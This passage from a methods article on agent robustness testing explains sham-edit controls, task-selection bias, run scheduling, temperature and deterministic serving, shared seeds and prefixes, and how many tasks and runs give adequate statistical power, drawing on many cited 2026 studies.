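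A sham edit also has to change about as much text as the perturbation it is compared with. On the question about managing at home, paraphrases flipped 6% of the smaller model's answers when they changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they changed 60%. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler control that added one irrelevant sentence to the start of every description. Colourful language flipped 26 points more answers than this control did, but only 17 points more than paraphrases matched for size. About 9 of the 26 points thus came from the size of the edit.

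Large edits are hard to match. For edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, the sham paraphrase came within half a percentage point of the target in only 43 of 196 cases, and changed too little in the rest. A paraphrase that changes too little makes the perturbation look more harmful than it is, so the mismatch strengthens the null results and slightly weakens the positive result for colourful language.

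A sham edit could be so disruptive that no real effect would exceed it. To check for this, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", where the answer ought to change. The smaller model changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than with paraphrases. The method also found a much weaker effect when a model had to label professional biographies as professor or nurse. Changing the person's gender to female consistently moved the model's scores towards nurse, although it raised the flip rate only 0.7 points above the paraphrase level.

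### From single answers to agents

These models gave one short answer to each question, whereas agents take many steps, which give a small difference more chances to grow. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about agents. The reasoning still applies, because a reworded request to an agent is also a compound treatment.

Most measures in the MedPerturb analysis ignore the direction of a change, so an agent test should compare average effects instead. Subtracting the sham edit's average effect from the perturbation's gives the loss specific to the perturbation. If a fluent rewording lowered the score in the running example by 2 points and clumsy English lowered it by 6, the clumsiness would account for 4 of the 6 points.

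Agent evaluations also need more runs. Yang and colleagues could read a model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" without sampling, and measures based on those probabilities were by far the most sensitive in their simulations. Testers can't read probabilities this way for an agent's whole run, so they must repeat runs in the sham arm as well as in the clean and perturbed arms.

For perturbations of tools, the sham edit must change the tool's output without making the task harder. If the perturbation renames fields in the shop's order records, the sham edit might list the same fields in a different order. If the perturbation makes the order lookup fail on the first call, the sham edit might return the correct record with an irrelevant status line attached. The failed lookup also requires an extra call, which the sham edit should leave out because it is part of the effect of a failing tool.

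The tester also has to check that the sham edit is harmless. A paraphrase that drops the order number makes the refund task harder, so the perturbation's effect looks less specific than it is. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in medical text, where a small rewording can shift the emphasis between symptoms.

### When a sham edit is the wrong control

Some studies test whether rewording itself changes a model's results. *The Wording Effect* (2026) generates new versions of benchmark problems, discards any whose correct answer has changed, and looks for results that flip from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, between the original and the remaining versions. The right control for these studies is clean reruns of the original wording, because some answers would change even without rewording. Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase would remove the effect being measured.

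A sham edit is also unnecessary when only the total drop in performance matters. A shop that wants to know how many refunds will fail when customers write clumsily can compare clumsy requests with clean ones and account for run-to-run randomness. It needs a sham edit if it also wants to know the cause, for example to decide whether to train the agent on clumsy English or on varied wording in general.

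The distinction would matter most if all mild perturbations had much the same effect. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, under 24 configurations. The configurations varied the paraphrase, the worked examples in the prompt and the temperature, and some added random strings or replaced spaces with tabs. Each choice had only a minor effect on performance, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that the types of perturbation are largely equivalent and may just be different ways of adding noise.

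If that is right, papers that report harm from typos have often measured the harm that any edit would cause. But the evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. Two perturbations can have average effects near zero yet change the outcomes of different tasks. The study also left out tool use and closed models, so it can't show that a failing order lookup and a misspelled request affect an agent in the same way. Even among text edits, the colourful language in MedPerturb is a counterexample, at least for the smaller model.

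### Selecting tasks the agent has solved

Perturbing only tasks that the agent solved in a clean run lowers the measured success rate on those tasks even when the perturbation does nothing. Evaluators may select tasks this way because the agent can't lose a task that it was already failing.

In one clean pass of the running example, the agent solves the 40 easy tasks and, on average, 20 of the 40 tasks it solves half the time. The tester keeps these 60 tasks. On a plain rerun, the agent again solves the 40 easy tasks but only 10 of the other 20, because their success probability is still one half. The score falls from 100% to 83.3%, a drop of 16.7 points with no perturbation. With the real perturbation, the agent would solve 47 of the 60 tasks, and the tester would report a drop of 21.7 points, only 5 of which come from the perturbation.

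In general, an agent with clean success probabilities $p_i$ solves $\sum p_i$ tasks in the selecting pass and is expected to solve $\sum p_i^2$ of them again. The spurious drop is therefore approximately

$$\frac{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum p_i}$$

This is the average run-to-run variance divided by the average success probability, or $0.10/0.60$ in the example. It is zero only if, for each task, the agent either always succeeds or always fails.

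Real agents can be further from that ideal than the running example. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use scientific simulation software, ran GPT-5.1 four times on 200 multiple-choice questions. The agent answered 42 questions correctly every time, answered 40 wrongly every time, and had mixed results on the other 118. If only the questions it answered correctly in one run had been kept, its score on them would have fallen by roughly 22 points or more in another run.

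*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested the model GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller. Its perturbation test used eight layouts of a pick-up task, chosen because the controller solved them without perturbation, and ran one episode per layout. The paper acknowledges that this selection sets the baseline at the maximum score and that a perturbation can only lower it. Under the full protocol, the controller solved 42 of 50 episodes of the same task. If every episode had the same 84% chance of success, an unperturbed rerun would solve all eight layouts only about one time in four. The real odds are probably better, because some layouts may be easy every time, but without a rerun we can't tell how many failures to expect by chance.

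Selecting failed tasks creates the opposite error. In the running example, the agent would solve 10 of the 40 failed tasks on a plain rerun, so an intervention with no effect would appear to add 25 percentage points. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared language models question by question: questions with high baseline accuracy mostly got worse, and those with low baseline accuracy mostly improved. It attributes part of this to regression to the mean, but the subject areas that declined differed between the Llama and Qwen families, which regression alone would not explain.

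The remedy is to select tasks on one set of runs and measure the effect on another. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what changes when users move from one commercial model to another, chose its benchmarks this way. It screened eleven candidates on 30 questions each, using three models and ten repetitions, and kept the screening data out of the main analysis. In the running example, the tester would select 60 tasks on a screening pass, then run new clean and perturbed passes on them. The agent would solve about 50 tasks in the new clean pass and 47 in the perturbed one, which gives the correct loss of 5 points for those 60 tasks.

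The selected tasks still differ from the full set, where the loss is 6 points, so keeping every task is simplest. Tasks that the agent never solves use up runs but add no noise to the comparison. If runs are expensive, the tester can drop tasks that failed in many screening runs, but will then miss any that the perturbation would make solvable. Dropping tasks that the agent always solves is riskier, because the perturbation may make the agent fail them.

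### Sharing clean runs between perturbations

Robustness tests often compare many perturbations with the same clean runs, as *AgentPerturb* does with its twelve. This saves money, but random variation in the clean runs shifts every measured gap by the same amount. In the running example, the score of a single pass has a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

Averaging over the perturbations doesn't help much when they all share one clean pass. For twelve harmless perturbations, the mean gap would have a standard deviation of 3.3 points with a shared clean pass and 1.3 points if each perturbation had its own. Rankings of the perturbations are safer because the difference between two perturbed arms doesn't involve the clean runs.

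More clean passes reduce the shared error. Suppose that a single pass has variance $v$ in every arm, and that the tester makes $r_0$ clean passes and $r$ passes in each of $m$ perturbed arms. Each gap then has variance

$$v\left(\frac{1}{r_0}+\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

and the total cost is $r_0 + mr$ passes over the task set. One more clean pass lowers the variance of every gap by about $v/r_0^2$. One more pass in every perturbed arm lowers it by about $v/r^2$ but costs $m$ passes, so the gain per pass is $v/(mr^2)$. The best division makes the two gains equal:

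$$\frac{1}{r_0^2}=\frac{1}{mr^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_0=\sqrt{m}\,r$$

The clean arm therefore needs about $\sqrt{m}$ times as many runs as each perturbed arm. With twelve perturbations and two passes for each, it needs seven passes. Dividing the same 31 passes equally among the arms would make the standard error of each gap about 14% larger and raise the correlation between any two gaps from 0.22 to 0.5.

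The rule applies to whichever arm all the perturbations are compared against. If the main claim is that perturbations do more harm than a sham edit, and one sham edit is the right size for all of them, the extra runs belong in the sham arm.

### Running the arms under the same conditions

Control runs are useful only if the perturbation is the only difference between the arms. A tester who finishes all the clean runs on Monday night and starts the perturbed runs on Tuesday morning may mistake the effect of a busier server for an effect of the perturbation. Anthropic advises running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days to average out such drift. In a robustness test, this helps only if every arm runs at all of those times.

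The tester can interleave the arms so that any server slowdown affects them all about equally. For each task, the clean, sham and perturbed runs start close together in random order, and the next repetition of all three takes place at another time.

Interleaving also evens out differences in which requests are batched together. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, sent 3,380 questions to a 4-billion-parameter model at temperature 0. Restarting the serving software changed the graded outcome of 1.38% of the questions on average. When Rane also shuffled the question order, 1.72% changed, because each question then shared its batch with different questions. Running arms in separate blocks likewise changes which requests share a batch.

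Compute limits must be equal too, and their level matters. The Anthropic experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 tested six settings and found a 6-point difference between strict and unlimited resources. Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but changed the success rate by no more than noise. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points, because agents could use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages. This works with generous limits, but with tight ones the container runs out of memory before the agent writes any of its solution.

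The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Across 227 problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, which could still distort a comparison where the real effect is 2 or 3 points.

The perturbation effect depends on the run limits, even when they are the same in both arms. An agent that has to repeat a failed order lookup needs more time, so a tight time limit will cause more failures in the perturbed arm. These failures count as part of the effect because a deployed agent would face the same limit, but a looser limit would give a smaller effect. The tester should report the limits and the number of runs that reached them in each arm.

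Retry rules can hide a perturbation's effect. If the test software automatically repeats every run that crashes, and the perturbation causes more crashes, the perturbed arm gets more retries. The tester should decide before the test which errors justify a repeat, and include only those that neither the agent nor the perturbation could have caused, such as a server outage. A run without any tool calls, which *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* sets aside before it counts successes, does not justify a repeat here, because a confusing request may have made the agent give up at once.

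Dropped runs cause a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure faults. Depending on the 23 missing results, the score on the full set could fall anywhere within a 4.6-point range. In a robustness test, the error depends on which arm loses the runs. Suppose five perturbed runs in the running example crash and are dropped, and all five would have failed. The perturbed score becomes 54 out of 95, or 56.8%, and the measured loss shrinks from 6 points to 3.2.

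If an infrastructure fault disrupts a run, the tester should repeat the run. If that is impossible, the tester can analyze the results twice, counting the missing runs first as failures and then as successes. If a conclusion holds both times, it doesn't depend on the missing runs.

### Why one pair of reruns is not enough

A single clean rerun is an unreliable measure of the noise floor because the gap between any two runs is partly luck. In the running example, two clean scores typically differ by about 4.5 points, but in roughly one pair out of four they differ by no more than one point. A tester who got such a pair would conclude that the test has almost no noise and would mistake the next 4-point gap for a real effect.

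The number of flips also varies between pairs of identical runs. Rane ran an unchanged configuration three times and compared the runs in pairs, which differed on 25, about 53, and 62 of the 3,380 questions. If each question flipped independently, the count for a pair would average about 47 and seldom fall outside 33 to 60. The wider spread suggests that a restart can affect many questions at once.

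Rane used these runs to check a rule for approving changes to the serving software. The rule rejects a change if its flip rate is clearly more than 0.5 points above the noise floor. Rane treated each of the three identical runs in turn as the changed configuration and estimated the floor from the other two. Two of the runs correctly passed. The third failed although nothing had changed, because the floor came from the pair with the lowest flip rate. Rane therefore recommends running the reference configuration at least three times, using every pair of those runs to estimate the floor, and doing some runs with the requests in a different order.

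The figures 25 and 62 come from one small model answering single questions at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten passes per configuration and showed that agents that sample their words and use tools have higher noise floors. But an estimate from one pair is no more reliable for these agents.

One pair of identically configured arms is still better than none, and a study may already contain one. In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) studied an agent that designs machine-learning models for six datasets and states its reasons as a list of claims. Two arms from different parts of their study had the same configuration, yet the accuracy of the resulting models differed by up to 4.8 percentage points and the number of claims by up to 11.4%. Lee and colleagues treated smaller differences elsewhere in the study as indistinguishable from noise.

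They also warn that one pair gives an order of magnitude rather than an interval. Their own results support this, with an accuracy gap of 4.8 points on one dataset and 0.2 on another. Both arms used the same three random seeds, so fixing the seeds did not make the agent reproduce its results.

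## What seeds, temperature and replay can hold fixed

Control runs measure how much outcomes vary by chance. A tester can also try to reduce that variation by setting the temperature to 0, reusing random numbers or restoring a saved environment. These methods remove less randomness than they appear to, and setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well the agent performs.

### Temperature 0

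At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so there is no random draw. The scores can still vary with the server's batch size, because a graphics processor may split one long sum into more or fewer parts, as *LLM-42* explains. According to the Thinking Machines Lab analysis that Willison quotes, servers without graphics processors have the same problem.

Such small differences seldom change a token. *LLM-42* sent 350 requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then under a normal load. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before they first differed, and some matched for all 512 tokens. But an agent run contains many model calls, so a near tie is more likely to occur somewhere in the run.

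Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their six agents at the temperature its model's developers recommend and at temperature 0. The table gives the mean score over ten passes and the standard deviation between passes.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
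| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread for any agent. The standard deviation rose for four agents and stayed the same for two. The increases may be due to chance, because ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

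The runs did diverge later. The median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B. This delay is too short to help much. In the Django example, the two runs diverged at token 94, still before the first tool call.

Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points on nano-agent and 15 on R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Devstral-2's scores barely changed, so testers can't assume that temperature affects all models alike.

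Temperature is therefore part of the agent under test. A perturbation may harm DeepSWE-preview more or less at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, and only one of those results applies to the agent that people use. The tester should keep the temperature that users will get and deal with randomness in other ways.

### What hosted models accept

Many hosted models don't let users set the temperature to 0. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven commercial models, each through two routes, such as the developer's own interface and a cloud provider. Each of the 14 deployments received 70 requests to judge whether a device's documents met a requirement, each repeated five times a day on two days. Eight deployments rejected temperature 0. Four Google deployments accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation,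 ignore it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that ran at temperature 0 without reasoning tokens through both Anthropic's own interface and Amazon Bedrock. Its verdict changed between runs on 4 of the 70 requests through Anthropic's interface and on none through Bedrock. Its full text changed on 31 requests through Anthropic's interface and on 2 through Bedrock. The model version and settings were the same on both routes, so a test report should name the route as well as the model.

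Turning down the amount of reasoning didn't help either. Suzuki tried this in eight deployments where the interface allowed it, and the number of requests with a changed verdict went up in seven of them.

An interface can also ignore a setting without warning. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, set the temperature to 0 on every call. OpenAI's reasoning models don't support the setting, but calls to them through the intermediary OpenRouter returned no error. So a log that records "temperature 0" doesn't prove that the model ran at 0. An easy check is to send the same request several times. If the answers often diverge near the start, the setting probably had no effect.

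Some variation appears only between days. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on every request in all five runs within a day, but one or two verdicts per route changed on the second day. Interleaving the arms also guards against this kind of drift. As practical precautions, *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with incomplete information, ran all the compared methods on the same day, fixed the model version where the provider allowed it, used three sampling seeds per episode, and repeated the experiment with an open model.

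### Batch-invariant serving

A tester who runs an open model on private hardware can also remove the numerical differences by using a *batch-invariant* server, which adds up the numbers for each token in one fixed order, whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab published code for this in 2025, and two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests in which SGLang answered the same prompts in 50 trials with varying batches. One prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every prompt produced only one in deterministic mode.

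Suzuki made a similar comparison with an open model, Gemma 4 31B, while eight programs sent requests at once. Without batch invariance, the text varied on 58 of 70 requests and the verdict on 5, but with it, every output was byte-identical.

Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into chunks of different sizes, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. Both matter for agents because each model call repeats the whole conversation so far. A busy server may discard the stored calculations before a tool result arrives, and then have to recompute them in a different way.

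In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang under such changes. vLLM's mode gave bit-for-bit identical scores in every comparison when running Llama 3.1 8B, but both programs' modes produced mismatches for every kind of change when running Gemma 3 4B. A tester therefore has to check the exact model and server in use. These results don't show how often an agent's actions would differ, because a mismatch in the last bit may not change a token. The team's own server, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It runs on only one graphics processor and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

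Estimates of the cost vary widely:

- LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, against 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version.
- Suzuki needed 18% more time.
- *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more latency with its own deterministic code.
- *LLM-42* found that a single request in deterministic mode cut the output of a server with eleven requests by 56%, because all eleven had to use the slower code.

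The studies used different hardware and workloads, and some measured time and others throughput, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. Newer designs avoid part of the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) pads every batch to a fixed shape so the server can keep using its fast code, and reports 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant serving.

Suppose a tester accepts this drawback, runs the agent at temperature 0 and makes the tools deterministic. Every clean rerun now gives the same result, so the noise floor is zero. But the gap between the arms still includes luck, because the agent follows one path for each exact wording of a request, and any edit, even a harmless one, can send it down another path that happens to succeed or fail. Sham edits can still reveal this sensitivity but clean reruns no longer can, so sham edits are more important in a deterministic test than in an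 ordinary one.

### Seeds and common random numbers

A *seed* is the starting value of a pseudo-random number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers. Researchers who simulate queues use this to compare designs. To find out whether a bank should have one queue or three, they simulate both with the same customers arriving at the same times. A busy afternoon then lengthens the waits in both simulations, and most of its effect cancels when they subtract the waits in one from the waits in the other. This technique is called *common random numbers*.

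If $A$ and $B$ are the results of the two arms, the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive if $A$ and $B$ tend to be high together, and zero if they are independent. A task from the middle group of the running example has success probability 0.50 in the clean arm and 0.35 in the perturbed arm. With independent runs, the variance of the difference is $0.25 + 0.2275 = 0.4775$. In the best case for shared random numbers, every seed that produces a success in the perturbed arm also produces one in the clean arm. The covariance is then $0.35 - 0.50 \times 0.35 = 0.175$, and the variance of the difference falls to 0.1275. For one pass over the 100 tasks in each arm, the standard error of the effect would fall from 4.4 points to 2.3. Independent runs would need almost four times as many passes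 to reach the same standard error.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the technique to comparisons between language models. Giving two models the same seed reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. Sharing a seed doesn't bias the comparison, because it changes only how the answers are paired, not how often each model produces each answer.

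Their proofs cover single-token answers. If more than two answers are possible, they also require the two models to be sufficiently similar. Neither condition holds for an agent whose answer is a sequence of hundreds of actions and sentences.

At temperature 1, the refund agent looks up the order with probability 63.7% and escalates with probability 20.2%. Suppose clumsy English moves 5 percentage points of probability from the lookup to the escalation. If both arms use the same random number for this choice, they take different actions in only 5% of cases, compared with about 55% if they use separate random numbers.

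Sharing a seed between the two arms works only if each random number is used for the same choice in both. An agent usually writes out its reasoning before it names an action, and sampling every token of that reasoning uses up random numbers. If the perturbed run contains one extra word, the number used to sample the action in the clean run is used to sample some other word in the perturbed run. From then on, the two runs use the same numbers for unrelated choices.

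Some samplers are less sensitive to small changes in probability. They add random Gumbel noise to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that, if the noise is the same, the sampler keeps its original token when that token's odds relative to the alternatives rise. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this kind of replay to write alternative versions of student texts, by recording the noise, changing the model's input and reusing the noise. Even with such a sampler, the noise is tied to a position in the text, so if one run has an extra word, the words after it are matched with different noise than in the other run.

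The *LLM-42* experiment suggests that once two runs diverge, they rarely match again on their own. For most requests, the next stretch of matching tokens after the first difference between two answers was close to zero tokens long. In a robustness test, rewording a request can cause that first difference within a few words.

The covariance then becomes small. If the correlation between the two arms' outcomes on a middle task were 0.05, the standard error in the running example would fall only from 4.4 points to 4.3. The standard error could also rise, because the covariance can be negative once the runs diverge. Sharing seeds takes no extra effort where the server supports them, but the tester shouldn't plan for fewer runs because of it.

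The benefit is larger for a perturbation that begins partway through a run. If the server is deterministic and the perturbation makes the order lookup fail on the third call, the perturbed and unperturbed runs with the same seed are identical until that call.

Fixing a single seed hides the noise instead of reducing it. Suppose that, with seed 42, the agent solves 23 of the 40 middle tasks in the clean arm and 11 in the perturbed arm. The measured effect is −12 points, twice the true one. On a fully deterministic system, repeating the test with seed 42 will give −12 again, but this adds no evidence because it is the same draw. To estimate success probabilities, the tester needs many seeds, with the same list used in both arms and each seed counted as one run.

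### Saved environments and recorded tool responses

A *snapshot* is a copy of the environment's files and databases at one moment. If every run starts from the same snapshot, the refund agent always finds the same order in the shop's database. The snapshot doesn't fix the machine's speed or the date. If the shop gives refunds only within 30 days of delivery, a task that was solvable in March may be impossible when the tester restores the same database in May, so the test environment also needs a fixed clock.

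For live services such as web search, the tester can record each response and return it whenever the agent makes the same call again. Both arms then get the same response even if the web has changed, but only for recorded calls. A run that takes a different path may make calls that aren't in the recording. If the test software sends those calls to the live service, the perturbed arm will probably receive more live responses than the clean arm, because the perturbation leads the agent to make unfamiliar calls, and the arms will then differ in more than the perturbation.

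Recordings also don't reflect the agent's own actions. After the agent issues a refund, a recorded order lookup will still list the order as unrefunded, and the agent may issue a second refund. Recorded responses therefore work only for tools that read data the agent can't change. Tools that change something need a working copy of the software behind them.

### Choosing when a tool fails

A test of failing tools needs a rule for when the failure happens. A seed can make the rule repeatable, but it doesn't make the failure equally serious in every run. Suppose the rule is "fail the third call". In one run, the refund agent finds the order, checks the customer's identity and tries to issue the refund, but the refund call fails. The agent then has to find out whether the money went out before it tries again. In another run, it finds the order and reads the refund policy before checking the customer's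 identity, so the identity check fails, and the agent can simply repeat it. In a third run, the agent escalates the case after two calls, so no call fails.

| The fault strikes | What stays the same between runs | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The third call | The position in the run | The action that fails, and how serious the failure is |
| The first call to the refund tool | The kind of action | What the agent already knows and has done |
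| The first refund attempt after a successful identity check | The action and the main facts of the situation | The wording of the conversation and the steps left |

Rules tied to the state of the environment give the most comparable faults, but the test software must be able to inspect that state. Rules tied to a tool are easier to write and are good enough if the agent nearly always uses the tool in the same situation. A call-number rule makes sense mainly for failures that occur at random, such as a network outage. Even then, one schedule is only one version of the perturbation, like one paraphrase of a request.

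Under any of these rules, some runs never reach the fault. Dropping them from the perturbed arm biases the comparison. Suppose that out of 100 clean runs, 20 escalate early and fail, while 80 reach the refund step and 70 of those succeed. The clean score is 70%. Adding a harmless fault at the refund step doesn't change these outcomes, but if the tester keeps only the 80 runs that reached the fault, the perturbed score is 87.5%, and the fault appears to raise the score by 17.5 points.

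The tester should keep every run in both arms and report what share encountered the fault. The difference between the arms is then the average effect of the fault rule over all runs. This effect may be small only because few runs encountered the fault, so it doesn't show how well the agent copes once a tool has failed.

### Continuing from a shared prefix

To measure how the agent copes with a fault, the tester can let it run normally until just before the fault, then copy the conversation so far and the state of the environment. This common beginning is the *shared prefix*. From the copy, the agent continues many times with the fault and many times without it, using fresh random numbers each time. Both groups of runs have the same history, so nothing that happened before the copy can cause a difference between them.

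Let $V(h)$ be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from history $h$. On a task with overall success probability $p$, the run-to-run variance splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[V(1-V)] + \mathrm{Var}(V)$$

The first part is the variance from randomness after the copy, and the second is the variance from randomness before it. Suppose $p$ is 0.5, with half of the prefixes giving the agent a 90% chance of success and the other half giving it a 10% chance. The total variance of 0.25 then consists of 0.09 from after the copy and 0.16 from before it. Comparing continuations of the same prefix removes the variance from before the copy.

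A single prefix isn't enough, however, because the fault may do more harm from some histories than from others. Write $V_0$ and $V_1$ for the success probabilities without and with the fault, and $\delta = V_1 - V_0$ for its effect from one prefix. With $m$ prefixes of a task and $k$ continuations per arm from each, the estimated effect has variance

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\delta)}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[V_0(1-V_0)+V_1(1-V_1)]}{mk}$$

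Running more continuations shrinks only the second term. A thousand continuations from one prefix would give a precise answer about only one conversation with one customer.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used continuations to find the step at which a coding agent lost a task. They did not test perturbations, but a robustness test would need the same machinery and checks. Their first agent ran Qwen3.6-27B at temperature 0.7 on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 100 steps per run. To rebuild an intermediate state of a failed run, they started a fresh container and reran the recorded commands in order. After each step, they compared the output, the list of changed files and the contents of the changes with the recording. They ignored differences in timestamps, temporary file names and similar values, and dropped the run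 at any other mismatch.

Only 70 of 94 runs passed this check. The others printed values that changed from one execution to the next. The runs that passed may not be typical, because tasks with unpredictable tools are most likely to be excluded. A perturbation test can avoid part of this loss by copying the environment when the original run reaches the branching point, instead of rebuilding it later. The copy must include running processes as well as files.

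Three further controls tested the continuations themselves:

- Shen and colleagues compared continuations from the very start of a task with ordinary runs of that task. If restarting changes the agent's behaviour in some unintended way, the two success rates will differ.
- They repeated the measurement at three points in a run with new seeds, to see how much the estimates changed by chance.
- They ran continuations with the full 100 steps as well as with only the steps that the original run had left. This separates the harm from a bad history from the harm of having little time.

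The last control is also useful for faults. A failed call near the end of a run may do great harm only because no steps remain to retry it.

Shen and colleagues reran continuations in which the system had killed a process. That rule doesn't suit a robustness test, where those runs should count as failures because a fault can lead to such kills.

A robustness test should also take its prefixes from a random sample of clean runs. Shen and colleagues studied failed runs from tasks that the agent had solved two to six times out of eight. In many failed runs, the agent is already bound to fail by the end of the prefix, so a fault can do little further harm.

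The method takes a lot of compute. Shen and colleagues made an average of 331 continuations per failed run to trace the success probability along the whole run. A perturbation test with one branching point needs far fewer continuations per prefix.

Their results also show why reading transcripts is a poor substitute, since a step that looks like an obvious mistake often isn't where the agent lost the task. They asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, then took 95 of the marked steps and ran at least 16 continuations from just before each step and at least 16 from just after. At 64 of those steps, the measured success rate didn't drop. Some of the 64 may still have done real harm, because 16 continuations on each side could easily miss a drop of 10 or 20 percentage points.

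Shared prefixes don't help with every perturbation. A reworded request changes the conversation from the first line, so the two arms share no history. For a fault in the middle of a run, the continuations measure the effect only in runs that reach it. If 80% of runs reach the refund step and the fault lowers their average score by 10 points, the average drop over all runs is 8 points.

Prefixes from clean runs also leave out any change in behaviour before the branching point. An agent that has had two lookups fail may distrust the third result even when it is correct, or may have learned to check its work. If the agent reads in the tool's description that the service is unreliable, it may plan differently from the start. Measuring these effects requires complete runs in both arms.

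## How many tasks and how many runs

The number of tasks and runs that a robustness test needs depends on the variance of the measured effect.

### The variance of the average effect

Suppose each of $N$ tasks gets $K$ runs in the clean arm and $K$ in the perturbed arm. For task $i$, let $d_i$ be the success rate in the perturbed runs minus the rate in the clean runs. Averaging $K$ independent runs divides the run-to-run variance by $K$, and the variances of the two arms add:

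$$\mathrm{Var}(d_i) = \frac{p_{i0}(1-p_{i0}) + p_{i1}(1-p_{i1})}{K}$$

The measured effect is the mean of the $N$ differences. For a fixed-task claim, its variance is $W/(NK)$, where $W$ is the mean of the numerator over tasks.

A new-task claim adds the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Write $B$ for the variance of the true effect between tasks, $\mathrm{Var}(p_{i1}-p_{i0})$. The total becomes

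$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{W}{NK} + \frac{B}{N}$$

Adding runs per task shrinks the run term, $W/(NK)$, but not the task term, $B/N$. Adding tasks shrinks both. In the running example, $W$ is 0.191 and $B$ is 0.0054, so the run term is larger than the task term until each arm has about 35 runs per task.

Repeats are less useful for estimating a single score than for estimating the effect of a perturbation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from some questions being harder than others. In a robustness test, most of this variation in difficulty cancels when the tester subtracts the clean result from the perturbed result on the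 same task. In the running example, unlimited repeats would remove 42% of the variance of the clean score but 97% of the variance of the effect.

Setting the temperature to 0 can move variance from the run term into the task term. Miller's example is a true-or-false test where the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. Answers to the same question no longer vary, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can't reduce it.

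### Power in the running example

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. With the usual 5% threshold, an effect counts as detected when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The table gives the power to detect the true 6-point drop on 100 tasks.

| Runs per task in each arm | Standard error, fixed tasks | Power, fixed-task claim | Power, new-task claim |
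|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 points | 28% | 27% |
| 2 | 3.1 points | 49% | 47% |
| 3 | 2.5 points | 66% | 63% |
| 4 | 2.2 points | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 87% | 82% |
| 10 | 1.4 points | 99% | 97% |

Most planners aim for 80% power, which takes five runs per arm here. With one run per arm, the test misses the drop almost three times in four. When it does detect the drop, the estimate is too large, because the true loss is 6 points and only a gap of at least 8.6 points passes the threshold.

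Power of 80% requires the true effect to be about 2.80 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the power. Solving for $K$ in a fixed-task test gives

$$K \ge \frac{2.80^2\, W}{N\Delta^2}$$

For a new-task claim, the task term alone can make the target unreachable. $B$ is 0.20 for the perturbation that made ten tasks impossible and ten others certain. If a perturbation with the same $B$ had an average effect of 5 points, a new-task test would need at least 628 tasks to detect it with 80% power, however many times the agent repeated each one.

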